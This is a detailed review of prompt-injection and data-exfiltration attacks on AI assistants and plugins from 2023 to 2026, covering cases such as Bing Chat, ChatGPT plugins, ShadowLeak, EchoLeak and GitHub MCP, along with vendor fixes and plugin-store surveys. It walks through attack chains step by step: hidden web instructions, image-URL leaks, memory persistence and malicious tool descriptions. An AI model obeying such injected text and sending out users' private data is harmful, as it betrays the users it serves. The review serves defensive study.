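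Critics reply that an attacker needs only one success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* argues that even the lowest attack success rates it reports matter, because a single exploit can compromise an entire system. Dziemian and colleagues add that a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

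The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. Falling success rates make it much harder for a thief to get into one particular person's mailbox. But a thief who will take anyone's mailbox can send the same message to a million people. At a success rate of 0.1% per message, the expected number of victims is 1,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. Because many of those people use the same model, most messages will probably fail on almost everyone, while an occasional one works on a large share of users until the vendor blocks it. For that kind of attack, how quickly the vendor spots a working message matters as much as the success rate in the system card.

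## The first demonstrations against ChatGPT plugins and Bing Chat, 2023

In early 2023, before benchmarks such as InjecAgent existed, a few researchers showed that text on a web page could take over an assistant, first in mock-ups and soon afterwards in products the public was using. A single successful run proves that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. None of these researchers reported a real victim.

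### Mock-ups and real products

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *More than you've asked for*, started with a mock-up in February because they had little access to commercial products. They built a chat app from LangChain, an open-source library for connecting models to tools, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The app could search, view the user's open web page, fetch an address, send email and read an address book. Every tool returned prepared content, and none could reach a real system. The team also tried a few attacks on real products:

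| Demonstration | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short hidden instruction makes the model fetch a longer one | Mock-up | Worked with 34 tokens hidden among 1,865 |
| An email makes the model send copies of it to every contact | Mock-up | Worked with an address book of three people |
| An instruction saved in memory takes effect again in a later session | Mock-up | Worked when the user asked about the last conversation |
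| The model coaxes out the user's name and leaks it through a search | Mock-up | Models often failed to ask for the name or send it, until the attack made them repeat the instruction in their own replies |
| A comment in one file changes the code suggested in another | GitHub Copilot | Worked, but much less well in larger programs |
| Hidden text in an open web page makes the chatbot ask for personal details | Bing Chat | Worked on a prepared page |

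The Bing Chat result came last. In Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, Greshake said the team gained access to Microsoft's chatbot only after releasing the first version of the paper. Bing Chat ran in Edge's sidebar and, with the user's permission, could read the page in the open tab. The researchers put their instruction on a page in font size zero. It took effect when the user chatted with the page open, even if they didn't ask about the page. The chatbot then tried to find out the user's name, and in another example it asked for credit card details to place an order.

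The demonstration targeted a real product, but the chatbot still had to persuade the user to type the private data. Microsoft replied that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. Greshake reported that Microsoft also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's hosting service, where he had published the demonstration, but that would not have stopped attacks from pages hosted elsewhere.

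By May the team had also made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize and follow an instruction disguised in an encoding. They used files on their own computers for these tests, to avoid leaving instructions where other people's assistants might read them. They gave no success rates, though they said their instructions often worked on the first attempt. The email that spread itself and the instruction that stayed in memory, probably the most alarming results, came only from mock-ups. The team could not test ChatGPT's plugins because it had no access to them.

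### A web page that reads the mail

Johann Rehberger, who had access to plugins, first found that a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin, although the user had asked only about the page. Tom's Hardware reproduced this in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* by adding an instruction to a copy of one of its own articles. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then opened Expedia and recommended three flights to Hawaii. It booked nothing, but text fetched by one plugin had triggered another, even though OpenAI had written at the launch that plugins would act "in response to a user's explicit request".

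For a theft, Rehberger needed a plugin with access to someone's account. Zapier's could read a user's email, Google Drive and Slack. On 19 May 2023 he posted a screenshot of an attack that combined it with WebPilot, a plugin for reading web pages. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog, sets out the chain:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page. A comment on someone else's page would do.
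2. The user asks ChatGPT to open the page. WebPilot fetches it, and the untrusted content enters the context.
3. The model follows the instructions and asks Zapier for the user's latest email. Zapier returns it, and the private data enters the context.
4. The model summarises the email in 20 words, encodes the summary so that it can form part of a web address, and adds it to an address on the attacker's server.
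5. The model asks WebPilot to open that address, which is the outbound route.

As in the hotel example, neither plugin was malicious. Each carried out the request ChatGPT sent, and ChatGPT was the confused deputy. The attacker needed no account with either company and no access to the user's computer.

Willison (2023) called Rehberger's attack the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT plugins. The screenshot is good evidence that the attack worked, since ChatGPT described each step in the chat. This version was not stealthy, because Rehberger had chosen to have ChatGPT announce that it was reading the user's email. Anyone watching the screen could have seen the theft in progress, though perhaps not in time to stop it.

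He did not say how many attempts he needed. The Tom's Hardware reporter guessed that ChatGPT might follow an injected instruction half the time or less, which is the closest thing to a success rate in the early reports.

The security researcher Thacker (2023) explained that a mail plugin can be attacked even if only its owner can use the assistant. An attacker doesn't have to log in, only to place an instruction on a web page that the owner's assistant later reads. Thacker suggested that a dishonest advertiser could spread such an instruction across millions of pages through ordinary ads. He advised keeping web-reading tools out of any assistant that also had sensitive access, which would have ruled out combining WebPilot and Zapier.

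### Pictures that carry data

The email theft used WebPilot twice, to bring the instructions in and to send the data out. Data could also leave without a plugin. ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, which uses typed symbols to mark headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the model writes the picture's address in Markdown, and the chat window loads it from there. If an injected instruction makes the model add private text to an address on the attacker's server, the user's browser sends the attacker that text when it loads the picture, without the user clicking anything.

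The attack therefore needs only untrusted content from a web page or video transcript, private data already in the conversation, and a chat window that can send that data out when it displays an answer. Approval prompts for plugins would not stop this leak, because displaying an answer is not a tool call. Rehberger showed that a made-up password from earlier in a chat could be leaked this way after WebPilot read a malicious page.

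The software engineer Roman Samoilenko had found the same route independently a few days earlier, at the end of March 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes his web page, which altered whatever a visitor copied from it so that the visitor unknowingly pasted the instruction into ChatGPT. He therefore did not use plugins even to deliver the instruction. The instruction could make ChatGPT add a single transparent pixel, as an image, to every later answer, each carrying the user's latest message.

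Samoilenko acknowledged the attack's limits. ChatGPT's output varied from run to run, so an instruction that had worked might stop working. Results also depended on the topic of the conversation and the position of the instruction in the pasted text. Earlier questions and program code leaked easily, but he found it "very difficult" to extract passwords or access keys. Alizadeh and colleagues found passwords similarly hard to extract in their banking tests two years later.

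The Tom's Hardware reporter could not reproduce Samoilenko's attack. ChatGPT refused both with plugins and with its own browser, saying that adding such an image to each answer was unsafe. Samoilenko had tested the March version of ChatGPT and had not yet tried GPT-4, so a newer model may explain the difference. The chat window would still load any image the model could be induced to include in an answer, and Rehberger was still extracting data this way in December.

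Bing Chat had the same weakness. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger described how an attacker could use a comment or an advertisement to steal other information on the same page, such as a password further down. He delayed the theft until two exchanges after the chatbot had read the page, to show that an attacker could keep control after the first answer.

A later Rehberger attack also used a web address, but without a picture. It made ChatGPT put the contents of a user's uploaded files into the address and then open it. A Tom's Hardware reporter reproduced the attack for *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*.

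### Leaking the link instead of the text

A long conversation is hard to fit in a web address. Many plugins could store one as a document, a diagram or even a video, but they gave the link to the user, and the attacker could not guess it. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* explains how Rehberger combined the two routes in September 2023. The injected instruction first made ChatGPT save the whole conversation through one of the user's plugins. The plugin returned a link to the saved copy, and the model put that link into the address of an image. This sent the link to the attacker's server, and the attacker could then open it and read the whole conversation.

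He did not need to know which plugins the user had installed, because the model could choose a suitable one. The attack worked with Doc Maker, which produced a document; Show Me, a diagram plugin; and HeyGen, which made a video with the conversation in its subtitles. ChatGPT required extra confirmation for his first version of the instruction but not for a more neutrally worded one.

This variant makes it harder to tell which plugins can send data out. Doc Maker never contacted the attacker, so someone listing the outbound routes might have left it off. It still became part of such a route because anyone with the link could open the document, and a second route could carry the link to the attacker. Limiting the length of image URLs would also have done little, since a short link can lead to a very long document.

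### Who repaired what

Zapier was the first to act, and soon after Rehberger's demonstration it required users to be signed in when they confirmed an action. An attacker who controls the model might also get it to follow a confirmation link in the chat, but the model could not supply the user's sign-in. Even if the model followed all the web page's instructions, the theft would fail unless the user approved it.

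The fix covered only Zapier. OpenAI later said it would bar plugins from its store if they took actions without asking the user, but Rehberger found that it did not enforce the rule consistently. He reviewed 445 approved plugins for Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* and found 51 that used OAuth. He tested only a few of these, so the count does not show how many were vulnerable, but he found more with the same flaw. A malicious web page could use one of them, Chat With Code, to make all of a user's private GitHub projects public. He wanted OpenAI to build confirmation into ChatGPT itself, because some developers never answered his emails and new plugins kept arriving.

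Both Microsoft and OpenAI had to deal with the picture route, which Rehberger reported to them a day apart. He reported it to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft told him that it had fixed Bing Chat. The browser would now load pictures only from a few Microsoft addresses, and his earlier attacks stopped working. Rehberger could inspect the list of addresses, and the browser enforced it whatever the model wrote, which was stronger evidence of a repair than a failed rerun alone. The list did not stop a web page from taking over the conversation, but it blocked the route he had used to send data out.

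When he reported the same problem in ChatGPT on 9 April, OpenAI told him that loading pictures was a feature and that it planned no changes. On 12 December, according to SecurityWeek, he published a blog post on how to exploit the problem with custom GPTs. He had created one called The Thief, which, unlike WebPilot or Zapier, was designed to be malicious. It posed as a game of tic-tac-toe, asked for the player's email address and password, and sent them to an outside server.

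About a week later, and more than eight months after the first report, OpenAI began checking picture addresses. Before showing a picture, the web version of ChatGPT now sent its address to an OpenAI server for a safety check. Willison (2023) found the design "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all outside pictures. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger called it a step in the right direction but listed several gaps. OpenAI had not published its rules for deciding what was safe, and pictures from unfamiliar sites sometimes still loaded. The check ran only in the web version, so the iPhone app remained open to the original attack.

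Rehberger also tried leaking one character at a time. He set up 36 picture addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them passed the check. He used this method to send the word "hi". Pairs of those nine addresses give 81 combinations, enough for all 36 characters, so in principle the check slowed the leak without limiting what an attacker could send. Each character would take two pictures, so a 20-character password would take 40, which a user or OpenAI might well notice. Rehberger suggested allowing only a handful of pictures in each answer.

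*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) noted that ChatGPT no longer offered plugins, but that OpenAI had only partly closed the picture route. The security company Tenable (2025) later found a way around the address check. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT was still automatically loading pictures from web pages it had just summarised.

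## Demonstrations against connected assistants, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Rehberger needed plugins from two companies to steal an email through ChatGPT. Within two years the major assistants could read mailboxes, calendars and company files through connections their makers offered, and researchers found ways to steal data from one after another. Vendors usually respond by blocking the route the data took out, so the cases are easiest to compare by that route.

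These were demonstrations by researchers, not attacks by criminals. Researchers publish the attacks that worked, so even a long list of cases can't show how often attacks fail. Most of the researchers also work for firms that sell protection for AI systems. An advisory from the assistant's vendor or an entry in a public vulnerability database is better evidence that a flaw was real, but many cases have neither.

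### Web addresses the assistant opens

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour researching a report. With Gmail connected, it could read the user's mail as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which an outsider sends the user an email that looks like office business and can hide its instructions in tiny or white text. The attack begins when the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's mail. The agent reads the attacker's email and a real one about a new employee, then requests a web address containing the employee's name and home address. The attacker finds both in the server's log.

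The picture attacks of 2023 sent data from the user's browser. In this attack, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it did not pass through an employer's network filters and nothing appeared on the user's screen. ChatGPT was already checking the addresses of pictures, but Radware found no comparable restriction on which addresses the agent could open.

The attack took several attempts to develop. The agent refused a direct instruction and then a disguised one. Later versions got it to open the attacker's address, but often without the personal data. Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes the same email and puts its success rate at 50% for the same user request. Neither gives the number of tests. Either rate is high for an attack that requires only one email. Radware had several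 working variants, so the two figures may describe different variants or different versions of the agent.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the firm, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes OpenAI's new rule against such attacks, under which ChatGPT would open a web address only exactly as it had received it. ShadowLeak had depended on the agent adding the stolen data to an address.

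By 26 September Radware had a second attack that did not alter any web address. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email supplies complete web addresses, and ChatGPT spells out the data by opening them in a particular order. Rehberger's two-letter leak in 2023 worked on the same principle. The user only had to ask ChatGPT for something involving Gmail. Radware says the technique extends to other connected services, such as Google Drive and GitHub.

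ZombieAgent could go beyond a single theft by persisting in ChatGPT's memory and spreading by email. A file that the user shared once could plant instructions in memory, and ChatGPT would then leak data before answering each later message. OpenAI had tried to stop chats from using both connectors and memory, but a chat could still read memory first and then use a connector. An email could also make ChatGPT send addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker, whose server would then email the same message to each address. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated lasting instructions and self-spreading email in 2023, but only in a mock-up. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025, almost twelve weeks after the first report.

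OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) sets out a stricter rule. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a separate crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain anyone's secrets. For any other address, either the agent must try a different website or the user sees a warning before the address opens. OpenAI preferred this rule to a list of trusted sites partly because many trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere.

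The rule applies to each address separately, but ZombieAgent encoded its message in the order of several addresses. OpenAI promises only to stop an address from quietly carrying a user's data, and treats the rule as one of several layers of protection. In March 2026 OpenAI added that most of the theft attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses, but it gave no figures.

Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's web tool, with a similar gap. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a website whose nested links led Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer letter by letter. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw, and by mid-July 2026 it had stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched. This closes the gap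 but makes the tool less useful, since people do much of their browsing by following links.

Rovo, an assistant made by the software company Atlassian, had no such rule when the security firm PromptArmor tested it in 2026. Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo then sends tickets and documents to the attacker's site inside web addresses, without asking the user for approval.

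Switching off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent the theft, because the setting did not disable Rovo's tool for opening pages. An administrator could therefore have wrongly believed the outbound route was closed. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May and published its findings more than two months later, saying that Atlassian had thanked it but had not fixed anything.

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes how asking Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise a web page leaked the user's chat history. Adversa AI told xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce the theft on 19 August.

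### Pictures in the answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailbox, files and Teams chats. The best-documented attack on it is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. An outsider emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Its answer includes a picture whose address contains sensitive data, and the employee's browser loads the picture. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, and the attack can leak anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the chat.

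Microsoft had prepared for this kind of attack, and EchoLeak had to get past four defences:

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removes outside links and pictures from answers | It missed some less common ways of writing them |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load pictures | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses for anyone |
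| References that show which documents an answer used | The instructions included one not to mention the email |

Microsoft had used the same kind of list to fix Bing Chat in 2023, but such a list works only if every service on it is safe.

The attack still needed Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email from a full mailbox. Ravia's team wrote a long email covering many everyday office topics so that many different questions would retrieve it. They showed that this worked for various topics but did not report a success rate. The attack is "zero-click" because the user does nothing unusual, but a given question may not trigger the theft. Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider uses an email to make the model reach data that the outsider could not. He compares the model to a program that runs with more privileges than the person using it, as in Hardy's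 confused deputy problem.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both published on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Reddy and Gujral overstate its novelty and use when they call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system. Rehberger had taken an email out of ChatGPT two years earlier, and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real customer. EchoLeak did improve on Rehberger's attack, because the user did not have to send the assistant to a malicious page.

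The public vulnerability record supports the main claims. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scores the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scores it at 7.5. Both rate the attack as easy, with no account or user action needed, and the exposure of private data as serious. Microsoft's score is higher because it counts the damage as reaching beyond Copilot and adds a small risk of tampering. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product, so Microsoft's assessment is stronger evidence than the finder's description.

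The record also contains an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no exploitation as of 14 June 2025. This agrees with Microsoft's statement that the flaw had affected no customers. A theft could still have gone unnoticed, because according to Reddy and Gujral the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or picture.

Other products' lists of allowed domains had similar gaps. In September 2025 Willison wrote about an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, which helps sales staff. The attack placed instructions in a public form for potential customers, and the agent followed them when an employee asked about the entry. Salesforce allowed pictures only from certain domains, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and used it to receive the contact details of other potential customers. Salesforce corrected the list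 and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

The email app Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form can record data contained in the address of an image request. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an attacker's email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Superhuman had issued a fix by January 2026.

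In May 2026 Willison reported a less obvious version in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening the message could load an external image, and the image's address could contain a working download link to the user's files. As in Rehberger's attack with Doc Maker, the attacker needed only the link to get the whole document.

### Places the attacker can read

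An assistant can also leak data by writing it somewhere the attacker has access. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes how researchers at the security firm Miggo sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini summarised their meetings, including private ones, and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. It then gave the victim a harmless answer. The Hacker News adds that in many companies' calendars the attacker could see the new event.

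The attack did not need to send data to an outside website, so a check on web addresses or pictures would not have caught it. Google had a separate model to detect malicious instructions, but Dataconomy (2026) reports that it missed these because they looked innocuous. Summarising a day's meetings and creating an event are both ordinary requests. The attack also got past defences that Google had added after another firm, SafeBreach, reported a calendar attack in August 2025. Google confirmed Miggo's finding and had dealt with it by the time the news came out in January 2026.

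Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that Willison used to show how one plugin can supply the whole lethal trifecta. The attacker files a bug report containing instructions for the assistant on a user's public project. The user then asks the assistant, Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, to look at the project's open reports. Claude reads the user's private projects and puts what it finds into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone can see it. In the demonstration, the leaked information included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

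By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the theft works only if the user has turned confirmation off or approves calls without reading them. Invariant Labs writes that many users choose "Always Allow", but gives no figure. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers who carefully check each action can avoid the attack.

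Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot fix this alone, because the flaw is not in the plugin's code. A user might well want an assistant to read a private project or to propose a change to a public one. Users can limit the assistant's key to the projects it needs, but Invariant Labs considers such limits too rigid and suggests a rule that allows only one project per session. The firm sells software that enforces such rules, but this one would have stopped the theft, because the assistant had to read from one project and write to another.

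The case has much less of a public record than EchoLeak. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, akhilesharora found no vulnerability number and no response from GitHub, and says a later report reproducing the attack went stale without an official reply. One blogger's unsuccessful search is weak evidence about what GitHub did.

Researchers at Zenity Labs demonstrated a similar attack on Cursor, in which a customer's support email could become a Jira ticket. When a developer asked Cursor to deal with the ticket, it could send a secret access token from the developer's code to the attacker. According to Willison, Cursor's makers replied in August 2025 that this was a known issue and that users should review each MCP server and connect only to ones with trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with a ticket system whose purpose is to collect messages from customers.

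### The vendor's own domain

Some assistants run code in a sandbox, a closed environment that cannot reach most of the internet. Claude's could still reach Anthropic's own domain. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* explains how researchers at Oasis Security used that exception to send data out of the sandbox in March 2026. The injected instructions made Claude search the victim's past conversations, save what it found in a file and upload the file to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the data was going to Anthropic.

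The attack started with a link that opened a new chat with a partly invisible message already typed. The victim had to click the link and press Enter. Another flaw let an attacker place a Google advertisement that appeared to lead to Anthropic's site but sent visitors elsewhere. When the report came out, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw and was working on the other two.

PromptArmor had used the same route in January against Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the user's files, as Willison noted at the time. The weakness resembles the one in Superhuman's list. Any large online service hosts both the user's account and strangers' accounts, and a rule that checks only the domain cannot distinguish them.

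### Theft without plugins

Assistants can also be attacked without plugins. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* stresses that the attack on Claude needed no integrations or MCP servers. Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that the security firm Varonis published in January 2026, needed none either. The Hacker News reports that the victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site. The link put the attacker's first instruction into the chat, and Copilot then took further instructions from the attacker's server, which could continue after the victim closed the chat. The attacker could ask where the victim lived, what holidays they had planned or which files they had opened that day. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published the attack, and business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

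Copilot already had private data and a way to contact outside servers, so a prepared link was enough to complete the trifecta. Varonis later found the same kind of opening in two assistants with access to company data, which gives a rough idea of how much the connections add:

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | RovoBlast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Atlassian Rovo |
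| Published | January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| User action | One click | One click | One click |
| Data within reach | Personal details and recently used files | Emails, calendar entries and indexed company files | Jira, Confluence and Bitbucket, plus connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace |
| Vendor's response | Fixed by publication | Fixed by publication | Fixed by 10 August |

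The products differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the user makes the same mistake in each column, and the harm depends on what the assistant can read. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Atlassian offers connections to more than 50 platforms and that customers cannot fully remove Rovo. The data left through Rovo's own research agent, which can browse any website. Varonis advised companies to disconnect services they don't use and to switch off browsing agents that nobody relies on.

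The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked the SearchLeak flaw critical on its own scale but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* explains that Microsoft lowered its score because the victim has to click, while the database assumed that no user action was needed. Microsoft's reading fits the attack better, since nothing happens without the click. Official scores can therefore rest on a mistaken description of the attack, and a difference of a point or two between cases means little.

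Connecting a mailbox or calendar also removes the attacker's need to get a click. In Reprompt, the attacker had to persuade someone to follow a link, which a cautious person might not do. In ShadowLeak, EchoLeak and the Gemini case, the victims only had to ask their assistant an ordinary question about their own work.

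## Surveys of plugin stores and reports of real attacks

Since 2023, researchers have surveyed whole plugin stores to find out how many plugins would help an attacker, which a demonstration of one attack on one assistant cannot show. Reports of actual break-ins are needed to tell whether criminals have used any of these plugins. The surveys are easy to misread because nearly all of them count what plugins could do. A survey could report that "35 plugins can harvest user data" even if no data had been stolen.

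### ChatGPT's plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues worked mostly by hand. They listed ways in which plugins, users and ChatGPT might harm one another, starting with attacks already known from phones and websites. Then they read the manifest and the list of functions for each of the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023. If a plugin looked risky, they installed it and tried the suspicious function in a chat. If a plugin gave them an idea for an attack that was not on their list, they added it.

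They counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account with another service, and 12 that could capture requests meant for another plugin. They stress that the cause may be a bug or carelessness, not malice.

One of the 35, PDF Exporter, turned a ChatGPT conversation into a PDF. To do that, it had to receive the conversation, which in the researchers' test included login details. According to its privacy policy, the plugin did not collect, store or share personal information, but its specification included nothing to remove such information before the plugin received it. The developer may have deleted every file immediately, but users had no way to check. Another plugin, ChatSSHPlug, managed users' servers and asked for the passwords or private keys it needed to do so.

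A plugin could capture another plugin's requests mostly through the wording of its description. Lexi Shopper, which recommended Amazon products, had "Amazon" in its description, and ChatGPT sent it a shopping request even though the user had asked it not to use any third-party service. Expedia's description included an instruction to use Expedia for every travel question. When two rival travel plugins were also enabled, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which one the user preferred. This was presumably just aggressive marketing, but someone trying to steal data could use the same technique.

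OpenAI thanked the researchers and replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that users and plugins were also at risk. OpenAI's reply could be true in a narrow sense, since a plugin that collects a user's password does not damage OpenAI's servers. One plugin developer told the researchers that it had reported its problem to OpenAI, which alone could fix it, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

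Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, followed the store until its last day, 9 April 2024, and collected 1,038 plugins. They report that 368 were subject to leaking developer credentials because anyone could open their manifest files in a browser. This was largely by design, since OpenAI required developers to host the file at a fixed address on their own site. Only eight of the files contained an access token that retrieved data from the plugin's server when the researchers tried it, and five of the eight still worked on the day the store closed.

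The same study found broken access control in 173 plugins, meaning that their servers returned valid data to requests from outside ChatGPT. Of these, 141 had never asked for a separate login. This is harmless for a server that provides weather forecasts but serious for one that holds customers' files, and the total includes both kinds. The 24 plugins that were supposed to require a login but answered without one are more worrying. OpenAI acknowledged the findings but said that fixing the problems was outside its scope.

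### What Actions asked for

Actions, which connect custom GPTs to outside services, came after plugins. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, gathered 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions they used in May 2024. They used GPT-4o to sort every piece of data an Action requested into one of 145 types, based on its description. In manual checks, the model chose the right type about 92% of the time.

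Nearly half of the Actions (49.84%) collected five or more items of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. This is weak evidence of snooping, because booking a flight can take five items. Stronger evidence comes from one of the study's examples, a GPT called Healthy Chef that suggested recipes using two Actions. One looked up recipes and received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other served advertising and received the user's whole request, including health details.

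OpenAI prohibited Actions from collecting passwords and access keys, but 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions had at least one that collected a security credential, usually a key for another service. Passwords were much rarer, at 0.7%.

The researchers also used a language model to compare each Action's requests with its privacy policy. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed every item of data they collected, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of the items. The study covers what Actions asked for. Measuring how much data ChatGPT sent them, and what they did with it, would have required running them all. A broader survey by Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, covered 786,036 apps in six stores and found 1,366 that collected sensitive personal data in violation of their own privacy policies.

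These figures are out of date because the store has closed, and users now get plugins from the directories inside ChatGPT and Claude or from public registries of MCP servers. But plugin developers still write the descriptions that the model reads, so the Expedia technique remains possible.

### Cross-tool harvesting

A malicious plugin can only collect data if the model calls it. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied how a tool's description can get the model to call that tool alongside a popular one. The description presents the tool as doing a small job that the popular tool seems to need, such as preparing its input, checking its output or explaining its errors.

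One of their examples starts with a legitimate tool for financial news, which requires a company's stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. The researchers added their own tool, advertised as a way to turn company names into tickers. When a user asked for news about a company, GPT-4o called the new tool first, even though it could supply the ticker and use the news tool without it.

Once the model calls the tool, the tool steals data through an ordinary parameter. The researchers built a location checker that seemed to need only the place the user was asking about. The parameter's detailed description also specified the user's current address, and the model filled in both. A tool that runs after another one can request the earlier tool's results, supposedly to check them, and then change them. The researchers call this polluting. For example, a fake checker of financial data raised a share price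 by 10% before passing it on.

Reviewing a tool in advance may not help. In the frameworks studied, a tool can load its description from the developer's server when it starts, so a reviewer may see a harmless description while the model receives a different one.

To find out how many real tools were vulnerable to such a companion, the researchers tested 66 tools from the libraries of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. They chose tools that needed no paid account or elaborate set-up. For each tool, a program called Chord used GPT-4o to write a malicious companion, then ran an agent on suitable tasks, five times with the companion meant to run before the real tool and five times with it meant to run after. The agent called the companion alongside 50 of the tools, and the companion harvested related data from 48 and polluted 45.

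The paper describes the 50 tools as vulnerable, which could mislead readers. Chord did not search for malicious tools and found none in either library. The researchers supplied all the attacking tools, and in practice someone would first have to install one. Chord also counted a tool as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in at least one of five rounds. The median success rate for harvesting was between 30% and 100%, depending on the framework and on which tool ran first.

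Four defences made little difference to harvesting in a smaller test on ten tools. Companions placed before the real tool harvested data in 49% of attempts with no defence and in 50% to 59% with one, differences the researchers attributed to chance. A detector that scans tool output for instructions finds nothing, because the companion's output contains only plausible data. Separating instructions from data would not obviously help either, since a tool description is meant to guide the model. The models in this study are old, but Hu and colleagues' malicious logging tool exploited the same weakness in GPT-5.

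### MCP servers in 2026

The newer surveys cover MCP servers, and together they give a rough idea of how common each part of the lethal trifecta is.

Untrusted content easily reaches models through tools. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 177 tools on 20 widely used servers and confirmed that 95 were open to indirect prompt injection. They counted a tool if text that an attacker could control would reach the model in usable form, whether or not the model would obey it. The count therefore doesn't depend on how well current models resist injection, but it also doesn't show how many attacks would succeed. Of the tools they checked for filtering, 92.3% passed outside text to the model unchanged. Some of this is unavoidable, because a tool that reads web pages has to give the model their text.

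The researchers also built a program that used only the tools' descriptions to guess which were vulnerable. It identified 94 of the 95, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. An attacker could presumably use the same method.

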